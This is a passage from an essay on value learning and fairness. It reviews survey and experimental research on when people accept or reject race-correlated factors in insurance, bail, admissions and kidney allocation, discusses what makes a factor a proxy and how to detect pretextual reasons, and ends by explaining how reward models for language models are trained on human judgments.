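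The students rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they agreed that the executive should charge the same price everywhere. The researchers had divided them into racial liberals, moderates and conservatives using a questionnaire. Liberals who read that the high-risk towns were mostly Black gave an average rating of 6.6. Moderates who read the same thing gave the next highest average, 4.9. Liberals agreed less when the high-risk towns were mostly white, though this comparison involved only 39 people. Conservatives answered much the same in both cases.

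Whether the liberals ruled out a factor correlated with race therefore depended on which group would pay more. People who say that race and gender should not count may likewise care more about a racial gap in life expectancy than about the gap between men and women.

In defending equal prices, liberals were more likely than other students to say that the company shouldn't use the statistics even if they were true. They were no more likely to doubt that the towns differed in risk, or to argue that equal prices would be more profitable in the long run. They seem to have still considered risk relevant, but no longer thought its relevance justified using it.

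In another experiment, 330 participants played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio, and set a price for a homeowner in a high-risk zone. The company needed to charge $100 in the low-risk zone, $200 in the medium-risk zone and $1,000 in the high-risk zone to make a fair profit, or $430 if it charged everyone the same. After naming a price, some participants learned that the three zones were 10, 30 and 70 percent Black, respectively, so the people paying the most were mostly Black. They could then change their price.

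| Racial attitudes | People | Cut the price | Raised the price | Left it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 52 | 27 | 1 | 24 |
| Moderate | 40 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Conservative | 48 | 2 | 9 | 37 |
| All | 140 | 38 | 11 | 91 |

About two thirds of the 140 participants left the price alone, and 27 percent cut it. But Tetlock and colleagues don't say how many had charged the risk-based price. Anyone who had started at $430 had already ignored the risk and had little reason to go lower. Among participants who had used the risk factor, the share who then gave it up is therefore probably higher than 27 percent.

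Liberals cut their prices by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22. Since only about half of the liberals made a cut, those who did must have taken off roughly $365 on average. If most of them started near $1,000, they ended up around $635, still well above the uniform price. That would be a compromise, like adding two years instead of four to the life expectancy of each kidney patient with A = 1.

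The wording may have prompted some of the cuts, because participants also read that some decision-makers feel they need to change their price after learning such facts, though others do not. Tetlock and colleagues also don't report how often people changed their price when given a second chance without the racial information. Still, neither problem easily explains why half of the liberals cut the price and only 4 percent of the conservatives did.

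A wish to feel or appear fair may also have contributed. Liberals who had learned about the zones showed more interest in a campus rally for racial equality and in African American cultural events, whether or not they had already had a chance to correct the price.

The bigger difference from kidney allocation is that participants priced only one policy, and nobody else's premium visibly rose when they lowered its price. If a hospital gives the kidney to the patient with 9 expected years, the patient with 11 goes without. Some participants who lowered the price might not have done so if another homeowner had to pay more.

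### When using a rejected attribute turns out to help

Information can also make people less opposed to using an attribute. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers surveyed 1,009 US adults in July 2020 about tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Half chose between a race-blind tool and one that considered race, and the other half made the same choice about gender.

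Among the 126 people who received no further information, 90 percent of those asked about race preferred the blind tool, and 76 percent strongly preferred it. Of those asked about gender, 65 percent preferred it. Each percentage comes from only about 63 people, so the margins of error are roughly 7 points for race and 12 for gender.

Another 120 people first read a short argument against blindness, presented as the view of some experts. The version about race explained that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go. Three prior arrests are therefore weaker evidence that a Black man is dangerous, and a tool that ignores race will overestimate his risk. The version about gender explained that women are less likely than men to commit a violent crime after release, so a gender-blind tool overestimates women's risk.

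The researchers scored answers from −3, a strong preference for the blind tool, to 3, a strong preference for the other one. For race, the reported percentages imply an average of about −2.2 among people who had not read the argument and close to 0 among those who had. The evidence of a shift was weaker for gender (p = 0.048) than for race (p < 0.001). The argument had similar effects on 209 computer scientists and 249 practicing lawyers, although lawyers have been among the most vocal defenders of blindness.

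Nyarko and colleagues interpret the average near 0 as ambivalence. But an average of 0 can also come from two equally large groups with strong, opposing views. A learner would have to treat these cases differently, because ambivalent people might accept either tool, while the opposing groups would need a compromise or a vote.

Another 613 people saw numbers instead of an argument. The blind tool would release 50 of every 100 defendants in each group. The other tool would release 30, 45, 50, 55 or 70 of every 100 Black or female defendants, and correspondingly more or fewer white or male ones. Support for this tool rose with the share of Black or female defendants it would release.

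The blind tool already provided equal release rates, so we would not expect this result from people who wanted only that. Some participants apparently wanted the disadvantaged group to be released at a higher rate. Or they may have assumed that equal rates were still unfair, perhaps because police arrest some Black people who should never have been in court.

The argument raised support for using race more than any of the numbers did. The researchers don't know why, but suspect that people found the argument's examples easier to relate to. The argument may also have been more persuasive because it gave a reason for using race, namely that the blind tool misreads arrest records, while the numbers showed only the results.

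When first asked, many people probably reject using race partly because they assume it will hurt Black defendants. Those who received no information answered almost exactly like those who learned that the race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants.

The survey also asked people to choose between two reasons for blindness, which resemble the process and outcome readings. The first was that categorizing people by race or gender is wrong, and the second was that doing so could put Black or female defendants at a disadvantage. Only 25 percent of the uninformed participants and 32 percent of the rest chose the second. The argument had more effect on people who chose the second reason, but the argument about race also increased support among those who chose the first. So someone who sincerely states the process reading may still make an exception to it.

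However, the argument concluded that the blind tool itself discriminates, and participants saw no reply or figures on public safety. A reply might have reversed some of the shift.

Learning about the correlation made people less willing to accept a factor in the insurance experiments and less opposed to using an attribute in the bail experiment. Both changes favored a disadvantaged group, as the outcome reading would predict, but they would affect a moral model differently. Someone who becomes less willing to use life expectancy might want to lower its weight for every patient, which doesn't require knowing anyone's group. Someone who becomes willing to use group membership might add years for patients with A = 1. If life expectancy is the only factor, only the second change would affect who gets a kidney.

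### Unequal errors and unequal outcomes

People may object more to unequal errors than to unequal outcomes. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An empirical study on the perceived fairness of realistic, imperfect machine learning models*, which Nyarko and colleagues summarize. Participants chose between a bail tool that used race to make racial groups equal in one respect and a tool that ignored race and left them unequal in that respect. They generally preferred the tool that ignored race when the groups differed in accuracy or in their chances of getting bail. They were split when the groups differed in false positive rates, meaning that people who would not have reoffended were more likely to be labeled high-risk in one group than in the other.

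A gap in bail rates could reflect a real difference in risk, but a false positive can keep in jail someone who would have done no harm. That may be why people gave more weight to unequal false positives than to unequal bail rates.

The forecast for the patient with 9 expected years is accurate, and late referral has shortened that patient's life, so objections to false positives don't apply to this case. They would apply if the forecast were wrong, for example because a formula underestimated survival in one group.

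### Test scores and family income

College admissions resemble kidney allocation more closely than insurance or bail, because giving a place to one applicant means refusing another. Munguia Gomez (2023), in *Fairness and Merit in the Selection of Advantaged and Disadvantaged Applicants*, surveyed 190 admissions officers and college counselors at a national conference. They chose between two applicants who differed only in that one had a higher household income and a higher score on the SAT, a standard admissions test. They also chose between two policies, one that would admit applicants like the first and one that would admit applicants like the second, with the same scores and incomes as in the choice between individuals.

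Of the participants who chose between individuals first, 70 percent picked the applicant with the higher score, but only 37 percent of those who chose between policies first picked the one that favored such applicants. Every participant answered the other question right afterward, and 40 percent gave conflicting answers.

Munguia Gomez attributes the difference to two standards of fairness. People think more about what each person has earned when they compare individuals, and more about how places should be distributed overall when they compare policies. Some of the difference may also come from the number of people a policy affects. In an online experiment where the policy would apply to only two applicants, 56 percent chose the higher scorer and 49 percent chose the corresponding policy, counting all 917 participants.

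*The Policy-People Gap* (Munguia Gomez and Levine, 2022), the journal version of this research, includes two supplementary experiments on how explanations and instructions affect these choices. Each had 595 online participants. In one, some participants read that the lower-scoring applicant had faced adversity, while others saw only the scores and incomes. In the other, some were told to rely only on the applicants' achievements, or only on the values of equality and diversity.

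| What participants read | Chose the higher-scoring applicant | Chose the policy favoring such applicants |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: scores and incomes only | 74% | 48% |
| First experiment: one applicant had faced adversity | 46% | 44% |
| Second experiment: no instruction | 67% | 40% |
| Second experiment: rely only on achievements | 82% | 70% |
| Second experiment: rely only on equality and diversity | 48% | 29% |

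Mentioning adversity changed the choice between individuals by 28 points and barely affected the choice between policies. People choosing a policy may already have thought about what a low income means for a student, while those comparing two applicants needed a reminder. However, the description listed adversity next to ability and potential, so some participants may have taken it as an extra qualification.

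A researcher's instructions can greatly influence the answers. Among people told to rely on achievements, 70 percent supported the policy that favored high scorers, compared with 29 percent of those told to rely on equality.

Other experiments by Munguia Gomez tested how people revise a judgment when they learn about someone's circumstances. Participants rated a college applicant based on academic results, then learned about the applicant's school and neighborhood and rated the applicant again. The disadvantaged and advantaged backgrounds were about equally far from average. For example, typical household income was at the 25th percentile in the disadvantaged background and at the 75th in the advantaged one.

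In the combined results from 1,541 participants, 60 percent raised their rating of a disadvantaged applicant. Only 43 percent lowered their rating of an advantaged one, and 38 percent left it unchanged. The two kinds of information moved the average rating in opposite directions, so the changes can't all be due to answers drifting when people are asked the same question twice.

That difference could affect how people judge a kidney rule. Adding four years to the life expectancy of every patient with A = 1 produces the same ranking as subtracting four years from every patient with A = 0. But if people are more willing to give credit for a disadvantage than to discount an advantage, more of them will accept the rule when it adds years than when it subtracts them.

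Participants who raised their ratings seem to have inferred that a disadvantaged applicant had worked harder for the same results. That reason doesn't apply to a patient who saw a specialist late, because people don't earn their life expectancy through effort. The 60 percent figure may therefore overstate how many people would give such a patient extra years.

### Describing injustice in general

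Telling people that society has treated some groups unjustly may change little unless they also learn how the injustice affects the decision at hand. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 US residents, one about hiring and one about bail. Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination in that area, then rated how fair decisions there were. Others only gave the rating, and the rest did neither.

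Everyone then judged an algorithm. One version, which the researchers call affirmative, was more likely to recommend people from historically marginalized groups than similarly qualified people from other groups. Another favored historically privileged groups, and a third treated similar people alike. The fourth came with no information about how it treated groups.

Reading about discrimination had no statistically significant effect on people's opinions of any version. On average, they rated the version that treated everyone alike above both versions that favored a group. For hiring decisions, they rated the affirmative version above the one that favored privileged groups, but for bail decisions they rated the two about equally.

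People disagreed most about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the version that treated everyone alike, while conservatives rated it as poorly as the version that favored the privileged. In bail, opinions divided most clearly by race, and white participants were more critical of the affirmative version than others were.

These results don't contradict the bail experiment by Nyarko and colleagues, because the participants learned different things. The paragraphs about discrimination included no mention of a particular group and no example of a factor that misrepresents anyone. The argument about arrests included both, and it justified the use of race as a way to correct a mistake. The affirmative algorithm favored one group among people with similar qualifications, which many participants regarded as another form of discrimination.

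The vignettes also left participants to decide which groups were marginalized. When asked, 82 percent named racial minorities, but far fewer named women or people with low incomes. Two people who rated the affirmative algorithm differently may therefore have had different beneficiaries in mind.

### What people think without being told

The survey of 576 people about COMPAS measured their beliefs about each factor before they were told the facts. Participants rated the factor's properties, such as its relevance or whether group membership can cause it, on a seven-point scale. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then estimated how much each rating affected the odds of someone calling the factor fair to use.

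Relevance had by far the greatest influence on whether people called a factor fair. Someone with a 50 percent probability of calling a factor fair would have a 71 percent probability after rating it one point more relevant. Believing one point more strongly that group membership causes the factor would raise the probability only from 50 to 51 percent, and that increase may be due to chance (p = 0.43). Even at the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, moving from the bottom of that belief scale to the top would lower the probability only from 50 to 44 percent.

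The evidence is less clear for the belief that using a factor harms protected groups, because the confidence interval allows for a drop in acceptance from 50 to about 33 percent across the whole scale. Some of the concern about groups may also show up under other properties. People were less likely to accept a factor if they thought using it could cause a vicious cycle, or if a person could not choose to change it.

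Participants disagreed about causes, but most seemed to reason from their beliefs to a verdict in a similar way. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore hope that objective data on causes could bring people closer to agreement. The insurance experiments count against this hope, at least where race is involved. Liberals and conservatives who learned that the high-risk towns were mostly Black disagreed more about prices than those who learned nothing about race.

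### Predicting the second answer

If people learn only that a factor they accept correlates with race, most will probably go on accepting it. In the insurance exercise, two thirds left the price alone even though they also knew who would pay more. People's first answer about an attribute they reject is less reliable. Nine in ten preferred a race-blind bail tool, but on average that preference had disappeared among those who had read two paragraphs.

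The argument about bail defended using race to correct an overestimate of risk, and the transplant network used race to find patients whose waiting time a formula had wrongly shortened. Adding three years to the life expectancy of patients with A = 1 would instead compensate them for a real loss, late referral, by giving them priority over others who will live longer. That is closer to the affirmative algorithm, which people on average rated below equal treatment. Yet many participants in the admissions experiments favored disadvantaged applicants over those with better scores. So neither the bail and transplant cases nor the experiments give a learner a firm basis for predicting whether most people would add the years.

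These results do give the learner good reason to expect disagreement, often along political lines, so a survey's result will depend on who takes it. Of the 576 people in the COMPAS survey, 196 came from Mechanical Turk, and 57 percent of these were liberal. The other 380 were politically closer to the US population. If self-described liberals, moderates and conservatives cut insurance prices at the same rates as those in the experiment, about 37 percent of a sample like the Mechanical Turk group would cut the price, compared with about 29 percent of a sample like the other group.

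Results from the United States may not hold elsewhere. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithms. Of these, 23 took place in the United States, and 11 were about criminal justice. In a country with a different history, people might care less about a racial gap and more about one between castes or social classes.

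Predictable disagreement also affects whom a learner should ask. In the insurance experiment, 52 percent of liberals and 4 percent of conservatives cut the price. A learner that guessed the more common reaction in each group would be wrong about 48 percent of the liberals and 4 percent of the conservatives. If a wrong guess causes a loss of L and asking reveals the person's reaction, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.48L for a liberal and 0.04L for a conservative. A learner that can question only a few people might therefore question mostly liberals, but it would then have to weight the answers by each group's share of the population. Otherwise, it would overestimate the public's willingness to give up the factor.

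## Whether an accepted factor is a reason or a cover

All five views assume that people mean what they say when they endorse a factor. Someone who says that life expectancy should decide who gets a kidney may well mean it, or they may prefer patients from one group, be unwilling to admit it, and name life expectancy because it favors the same patients. In the insurance experiment, nine of the 48 conservatives raised their price after learning that the high-risk zone was mostly Black, although the risk had not changed. If an endorsement is only a cover, a value learner that follows it is following the attribute people claimed to reject.

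To say when this has happened, we need to know what makes a correlated factor a proxy, and writers on discrimination disagree about that.

### When a postal code is a proxy for race

Suppose a bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses postal codes to predict who will repay a loan, and as a result turns down a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. Hellman's *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025) uses this case to compare several accounts of what a proxy is. She takes the problem's name from the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson. Johnson's *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025) separates the hard problem of explaining what makes a feature a proxy from the practical problem that an algorithm forbidden to use postal codes will find the next best substitute.

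The simplest definition of a proxy, a factor that correlates with a rejected attribute, is too broad. It counts postal codes in the United States as proxies for race, but nearly everything correlates with race a little, and the size of the correlation depends on where we look. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of definitions, Michael Carl Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates with race in the United States as a whole, not in Georgia, and strongly in Atlanta. He also points out that a genetic test for the sickle cell allele correlates with race, yet it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle cell anemia.

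Kilbertus and colleagues give a narrower, causal definition, in which a proxy is something the attribute affects and that people choose to label as a proxy. The postal code qualifies if race influences where people can live. Tschantz doubts that a proxy has to be an effect of the attribute. An employer who wanted to avoid workers with high medical costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Health affects both willingness and medical costs, and neither causes the other, but the question would still help the employer avoid those workers.

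On other accounts, whether a factor is a proxy depends on why it is useful. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer that may not use genetic information but does use membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims because members tend to carry the gene, and it would stop predicting them if the insurer knew who did. Hellman thinks this account fails to count postal code as a proxy for race, because postal code also tracks income and wealth and so would still help a bank predict repayment if it knew everyone's race. She takes the account to require that a proxy's usefulness come only from its link to the attribute, but under the definition Tschantz quotes from Prince and Schwarcz, it need only come from that link "at least in part." By that definition, postal code probably is a proxy, and so is life expectancy in the blind model, which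 owes a fifth of its weight to group membership.

As Hellman reports Johnson's view, a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against their group. A postal code qualifies if segregation explains who lives there. The Facebook group doesn't qualify, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even in a society that had always treated them well. Johnson doesn't require the feature to correlate with the group today, and she considers the usual focus on correlation a mistake.

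In US constitutional law, the test is intention. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favored veterans for civil service jobs, at a time when 97.7 percent of veterans were men. The Court would have treated the law as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because it would hurt women, not merely despite that effect. By this standard, the postal code is not a proxy unless someone at the bank chose it to keep Black applicants out, and a learning algorithm would hardly ever count as using a proxy.

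| What makes a factor a proxy | Postal code in lending | Life expectancy in the kidney example |
|---|---|---|
| It correlates with the attribute | Proxy | Proxy |
| The attribute affects it, and people label it a proxy | Proxy if people say so | Not a proxy, since people accept it |
| It is useful only because of the attribute | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |
| It is useful partly because of the attribute | Probably a proxy | Proxy in the blind model |
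| Past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Proxy | Proxy so far as discrimination caused the late referrals |
| Someone chose it in order to reach the group | Proxy only if the bank did so | Proxy only if people endorsed it for that purpose |

Hellman doesn't think we can choose among these accounts by asking what a proxy really is, because people use the word in all these ways. She suspects that Johnson's test cases, which rely on whether a use "feels morally dubious," actually test whether we should treat using the feature as if it were using the attribute. She thinks this is the question worth asking, and her answer depends on what discrimination is and why some attributes deserve protection.

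Hellman illustrates the dispute over discrimination with an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously rates a Black candidate, Jamal, as less qualified. Jack has discriminated if it is enough that race caused his decision, but not if discrimination requires him to take race as a reason. Hellman holds the causal view. She also thinks attributes such as race deserve protection because unequal treatment based on them is especially likely to express contempt. A feature should therefore count as a proxy if the attribute is among its causes and using the feature expresses much the same thing as using the attribute. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, clearly meets this test. Favoring applicants whose parents did not go to college does not, even if a university does it to admit more Black and Latino students. The postal code is a closer case.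 If it counts, that is because people associate lending by neighborhood with its racial history. Life expectancy seems a weaker candidate, since few people would see contempt for a race in giving a kidney to the patient who will live longer.

Tschantz breaks the idea of a proxy into elements that can hold to different degrees, rather than settling on a definition: whether the feature can recover the attribute, whether the model uses the feature, whether the model lacks the attribute itself, whether the results differ by group, and whether one of these facts causes another. The more of these elements hold, and the more strongly, the better the word "proxy" fits. He warns that a ban on proxies as such would have to adopt an artificially narrow meaning or rule out almost every model. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law article, argues that every proposed definition assumes something about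 how race and the proxy are related, and that these assumptions can have far-reaching effects on how models are built and regulated.

A value learner has an advantage over a court here because it can ask the people whose values it is learning Hellman's question. Researchers can describe the postal code or the late referrals and ask whether using them is as objectionable as using race. They can't determine people's intentions by asking, since anyone who uses life expectancy as a cover will deny it, perhaps sincerely.

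*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests looking at how much a factor contributes to legitimate goals. Suppose a bank may not consider marital status but finds that divorced people default more often. It could instead look at whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. If a factor closely tracks a forbidden attribute and does little for any lawful goal, it is hard to believe that the bank is using it innocently. Life expectancy contributes a lot to the legitimate goals of kidney allocation, so this test gives little reason to suspect that it is a cover there. But a factor that is generally a good reason can still be used as an excuse in particular cases.

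### Reasons that change with the candidate

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies in which participants made hiring or college admissions decisions that the candidates' gender or race could sway. Participants justified biased choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. This let them appear unbiased to others and to themselves. The studies covered people who favored their own group and people who favored another, so the habit is not limited to people hostile to outsiders.

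*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports a similar result in hiring for jobs that people associate with one gender, such as police chief. Participants redefined what the job required to match the strengths of the applicant whose gender they favored, rather than seeing the male and female applicants as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicants' gender.

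Both papers are about hiring and college admissions, where people can argue at length about what makes a good candidate. A kidney program leaves less room for argument, but it also has competing factors. Suppose again that people give 0.10 points for each expected year of life and 0.20 for each year on the waiting list. One patient has 12 expected years and has waited 2 years, and another has 8 expected years and has waited 4. Both score 1.6. If they belong to different groups, the half-point penalty on A is the only difference in their scores, and respondents pick the patient with A = 0 with probability 0.62. If that patient has the 12 expected years, respondents can explain that life expectancy matters most. If that patient has waited 4 years, they can explain that waiting time does. Nobody who saw only one of these choices could object to the explanation given for it.

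The pattern appears only across choices. Respondents pick the patient with 12 expected years 62 percent of the time when that patient has A = 0, and 38 percent of the time when the group labels are swapped. Researchers can measure this difference by swapping the labels at random. Fitting the model with A included would assign the difference to A and leave the other two weights unchanged, provided the penalty is the same in every comparison. If people change how much weight they give life expectancy depending on whom it helps, the model needs a separate weight for it in each situation.

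Comparing two patients from the same group helps show whether life expectancy is a reason or a cover, because neither patient can be favored for their group. In these comparisons, people choose a patient with 16 expected years over one with 4 years 77 percent of the time. If life expectancy were only a cover, they would do so about 50 percent of the time.

A more calculating respondent could pass that test by consistently ranking patients by life expectancy, even two patients from the same group, knowing that this favors their own group overall. To catch this, researchers could invent two hospitals, one where patients with A = 0 live longer and one where patients with A = 1 do, and ask different respondents about each. If 80 percent endorse ranking by life expectancy when it helps the first group and 60 percent when it helps the second, some people's endorsement depends on who benefits.

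Uhlmann and Cohen's result also supports asking people about factors before showing them any patients, as the Duke researchers do. People who have already said how much life expectancy and waiting time should count will find it harder to change those weights to favor a particular patient.

### Finding a hidden preference in choices alone

Economists have developed a test that doesn't rely on anyone's explanations. Cunningham and de Quidt (2022), in *Implicit Preferences*, begin with a manager who compares job applicants two at a time. The applicants are men and women, and each has either an MBA or a PhD. The manager picks the woman whenever the qualifications are the same and the man whenever they differ:

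- The woman with an MBA beats the man with an MBA.
- The man with an MBA beats the woman with a PhD.
- The woman with a PhD beats the man with a PhD.
- The man with a PhD beats the woman with an MBA.

These choices go in a circle, so no fixed set of scores can produce them. Favoring women only to break ties doesn't explain them either. A manager who did that and valued MBAs more than PhDs would pick the man with an MBA over the woman with a PhD, and the woman with an MBA over the man with a PhD. This manager picks the man both times. The natural interpretation is that the manager favors women when gender is the only difference, and men when another difference makes the preference harder to see.

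Cunningham and de Quidt turn this intuition into a model. The value of candidate x, when the manager compares x with z, is

u(x, z) = v(x) + Σ xᵢ κᵢ θᵢ(x, z)

Here v(x) is the candidate's explicit value, which doesn't depend on the comparison. Each attribute xᵢ is either 1 or −1, and for gender, 1 can stand for a man. The sign of κᵢ gives the direction of the hidden, or implicit, preference, so a positive κ for gender favors men. The term θᵢ is how much that preference influences the comparison. The key assumption, called dilution, is that this influence grows when the candidates also differ in other ways.

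Let θ_same be the influence of gender when the qualifications match and θ_mixed its influence when they differ. The two choices of a woman imply

v(woman, MBA) − v(man, MBA) > 2κθ_same

v(woman, PhD) − v(man, PhD) > 2κθ_same

and the two choices of a man imply

v(man, MBA) − v(woman, PhD) > −2κθ_mixed

v(man, PhD) − v(woman, MBA) > −2κθ_mixed

(Any hidden preference between the degrees cancels when we add the last two lines, so it is left out.) If we add all four, every explicit value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and what remains is

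κ × (θ_mixed − θ_same) > 0

θ_mixed is at least as large as θ_same by the dilution assumption, so κ must be positive. The manager has a hidden preference for men, whatever each candidate's explicit value.

The choices don't show which kind of hidden preference the manager has. Cunningham and de Quidt describe three psychological explanations that fit them. The manager may prefer men but follow a rule against passing over an equally qualified woman. The manager may prefer men but want to look fair, and picking a man over a woman with the same degree would reveal the preference most clearly. Or the manager may have a good feeling about male candidates without knowing why, and can discount the feeling only when gender is plainly its source.

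Which explanation is true matters for a value learner. A manager with an unconscious association would presumably be glad to have its influence removed. But if the manager only wants to look fair, they disavowed gender without meaning it, and a learner that excludes gender is holding them to a public statement rather than describing what they privately value. Excluding gender may still be right, especially for a public policy.

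Cunningham and de Quidt used the test to reanalyze two published data sets and found evidence of implicit selfishness and implicit attitudes to risk in one, and of implicit racial discrimination in the other. The test also works with ratings. If the manager sets salaries for pairs of new employees and has a hidden preference for men, a man can be expected to get a lower salary when the woman paired with him has the same qualification than when she has a different one.

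### Running the test on kidney patients

A value learner could run the same test with the two profiles that tied at 1.6 points. It would invent four patients, one with each profile in each group. Each respondent would choose between patients in all four pairs that cross the groups, with these questions scattered among others so that the pattern isn't obvious. Someone who picks the patient with A = 1 whenever the profiles match, and the patient with A = 0 whenever they differ, has a hidden preference for patients with A = 0.

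A constant penalty doesn't produce this pattern. If A = 1 always takes half a point off, respondents pick the patient with A = 0 with probability 0.62 in all four comparisons. The test therefore supplements fitting the model with the attribute included. That fit measures the constant part of a preference but would average out a preference that changes direction.

Researchers have to look at individuals, because totals can mislead. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents decide by profile and use A only to break ties, in favor of A = 1. The other 40 always pick the patient with A = 0. When the profiles match, 40 percent of choices go to the patient with A = 0. When they differ, each of the 60 picks that patient half the time, so the share rises to 70 percent. The population seems to reverse its preference, as the manager did, although every respondent is consistent.

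Individual answers are noisy, however. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would show the suspicious pattern 1 time in 16, and would equally often show the opposite pattern, which indicates a hidden preference for A = 1. If 12 percent of respondents in a large sample show the first pattern and 6 percent show the second, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers would still need to repeat the questions to learn which of the 12 percent have the hidden preference.

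### When merit is the reason for favoring a group

People who favor a group aren't always hiding something. In *Discrimination Preferences*, Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026) analyzed more than 60,000 anonymous decisions by 3,537 UK adults, a sample representative of the population by age, ethnicity and sex. In the main experiments, participants awarded bonuses to six workers from a pool, usually of 12, who had all already done the same assignment. Half of each pool came from one group and half from another, such as men and women, Black and white workers, or LGBTQ+ workers and others. Participants could choose how many bonuses went to each group or ask for a random draw, but they couldn't pick individuals.

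The researchers told participants how much of the assignment the workers in each group had completed, and separately set how much participants would earn by choosing each group. This let the researchers distinguish a wish to reward work from a wish to make money.

When both groups had done equally well on average and participants had no money at stake, between 89 and 95 percent of participants, depending on the kind of group, refused to favor either one. When one group had done better on average, between 39 percent (for LGBTQ+ status) and 58 percent (for gender) favored it, though they still had nothing to gain. Between 37 percent (for gender) and 50 percent (for LGBTQ+ status) still refused to favor either group. The two groups' results overlapped, so participants knew that some bonuses would go to people who had done less than others who got nothing.

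Gagnon and Nosenzo call this a paradox of meritocracy. Merit gives people a reason to reject discrimination between groups that have done equally well, but also a reason to discriminate when one group has done better and nobody knows what each member contributed. Money also mattered, but less than economists might expect. Three quarters of participants gave up earnings rather than favor one of two equally productive groups, and 32 percent did so rather than favor the more productive one. On average, only 21 percent maximized their own earnings.

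The reverse of the usual problem occurs when an attribute that people usually reject stands in for a factor they accept. If a kidney survey left life expectancy out of its profiles, respondents who care only about years of life might favor patients with A = 0 because they guess that those patients will live longer. Stating each patient's life expectancy prevents this, because the group then gives no further information about it. In the kidney example, people know E and still subtract half a point for A = 1, so the penalty is harder to explain as a concern for life expectancy.

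People who know the accepted factor but are still influenced by group membership don't necessarily have a bad motive, though. In *Statistically Inaccurate and Morally Unfair Judgements via Base Rate Intrusion*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017) gave people tasks in which facts about the individuals made their groups' averages irrelevant, so ignoring the groups was both accurate and fair. Participants still let the averages for gender, race, nationality and age influence them. Similarly, someone who has read that a patient has 11 expected years may still mark the patient down a little for belonging to a group that averages 8. That person is making a mistake, and a value learner that removes its effect is helping them.

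### Mistaking a reason for a cover

A learner that looks for pretexts will sometimes mistake a sincere reason for one. Someone who cares only about life expectancy, and ranks 100 patients from each group by it, gives 69 of 100 kidneys to patients with A = 0. Someone using life expectancy as a cover would produce the same split, so the split by itself can't be evidence of a cover.

If pretexts are uncommon, many of the people flagged by even a fairly good test will be sincere. Suppose that 10 percent of respondents use life expectancy as a cover, and that a test flags 60 percent of them and 6 percent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, it flags 60 who are using a cover and 54 who are sincere. If the learner threw out the endorsements of everyone flagged, nearly half of those endorsements would be sincere. If only 2 percent of respondents used a cover, the test would flag about five sincere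 people for each person using one.

Discarding the factor altogether would also do harm. If life expectancy is the only factor and the learner drops it, the kidneys go to patients at random, and the recipients' total expected survival falls from about 1,358 years to 1,000. That is a loss of about 358 years, compared with 39 from residualizing. Wrongly treating a factor as a cover also overrides what people plainly said, and this would happen mostly to people whose views happen to have unequal effects.

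One person's bad motive doesn't invalidate the factor for others. The reason for counting life expectancy still holds even if some people who give it are glad about which group it helps. Hellman's causal view of discrimination gives intention no special importance. For her, a university's wish to admit more minority students doesn't settle the matter, and neither does the fact that nobody meant to exclude women when an algorithm marked down graduates of Wellesley. Intention matters a great deal in US constitutional law, but courts usually have one decision-maker to examine. A value learner has hundreds of respondents with different motives, and the sincere ones are enough to establish that life expectancy should count.

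How much an accepted factor should count is a separate question, and the learner can often answer it without judging anyone's motives. It can estimate the weight on life expectancy from choices between patients in the same group, where people who use life expectancy as a cover have no opportunity to exaggerate its importance. Respondents who don't care about life expectancy will lower the average weight, as they should. The method works less well for calculating respondents who apply a convenient rule everywhere, and the two invented hospitals are a better check on them.

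In lending, practitioners typically remove a feature once they identify it as a proxy, but Sharma proposes adjusting it instead. In one hypothetical example, the length of an applicant's credit history helps predict repayment but can also reveal age, which US lenders are not allowed to use. A lender could cap the number of years it counts, so that a very long history no longer reveals that an applicant is old but a short one still helps predict repayment.

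Researchers should apply the same test to every factor people endorse, including those that help a disadvantaged group. Norton and colleagues found that people bent their criteria to favor outsiders as well as their own group. A researcher who is suspicious of life expectancy as a factor because it favors patients with A = 0 should be equally ready to ask whether some respondents endorse waiting time, or credit for late referral, because these favor patients with A = 1.

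## The same conflict in language models trained on human judgments

A researcher can correct a kidney model with a few named inputs because the weight of each input is visible. Developers also train language models on people's judgments, but these models take ordinary prose as input. If a hospital gave a language model the doctors' notes on two patients, the notes would have no separate entry for race to delete, and computers can often predict patients' race from such notes.

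### How a reward model learns

Many developers turn people's judgments into a reward model, a network that scores answers. Raters see a prompt and two answers, and pick the better one. If x is the prompt, y and y′ are the answers and r is the score, the model assumes that

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

This is the logistic formula Freedman used for kidney patients, except that a network computes the score from the text instead of adding up weighted features. Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the raters' actual choices. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

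In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) consider it implausible that anyone could list every feature of a text that affects raters' choices. The network has to learn the features itself. It may miss one that mattered to raters, which causes omitted-variable bias, or reward one that only correlates with what they wanted.

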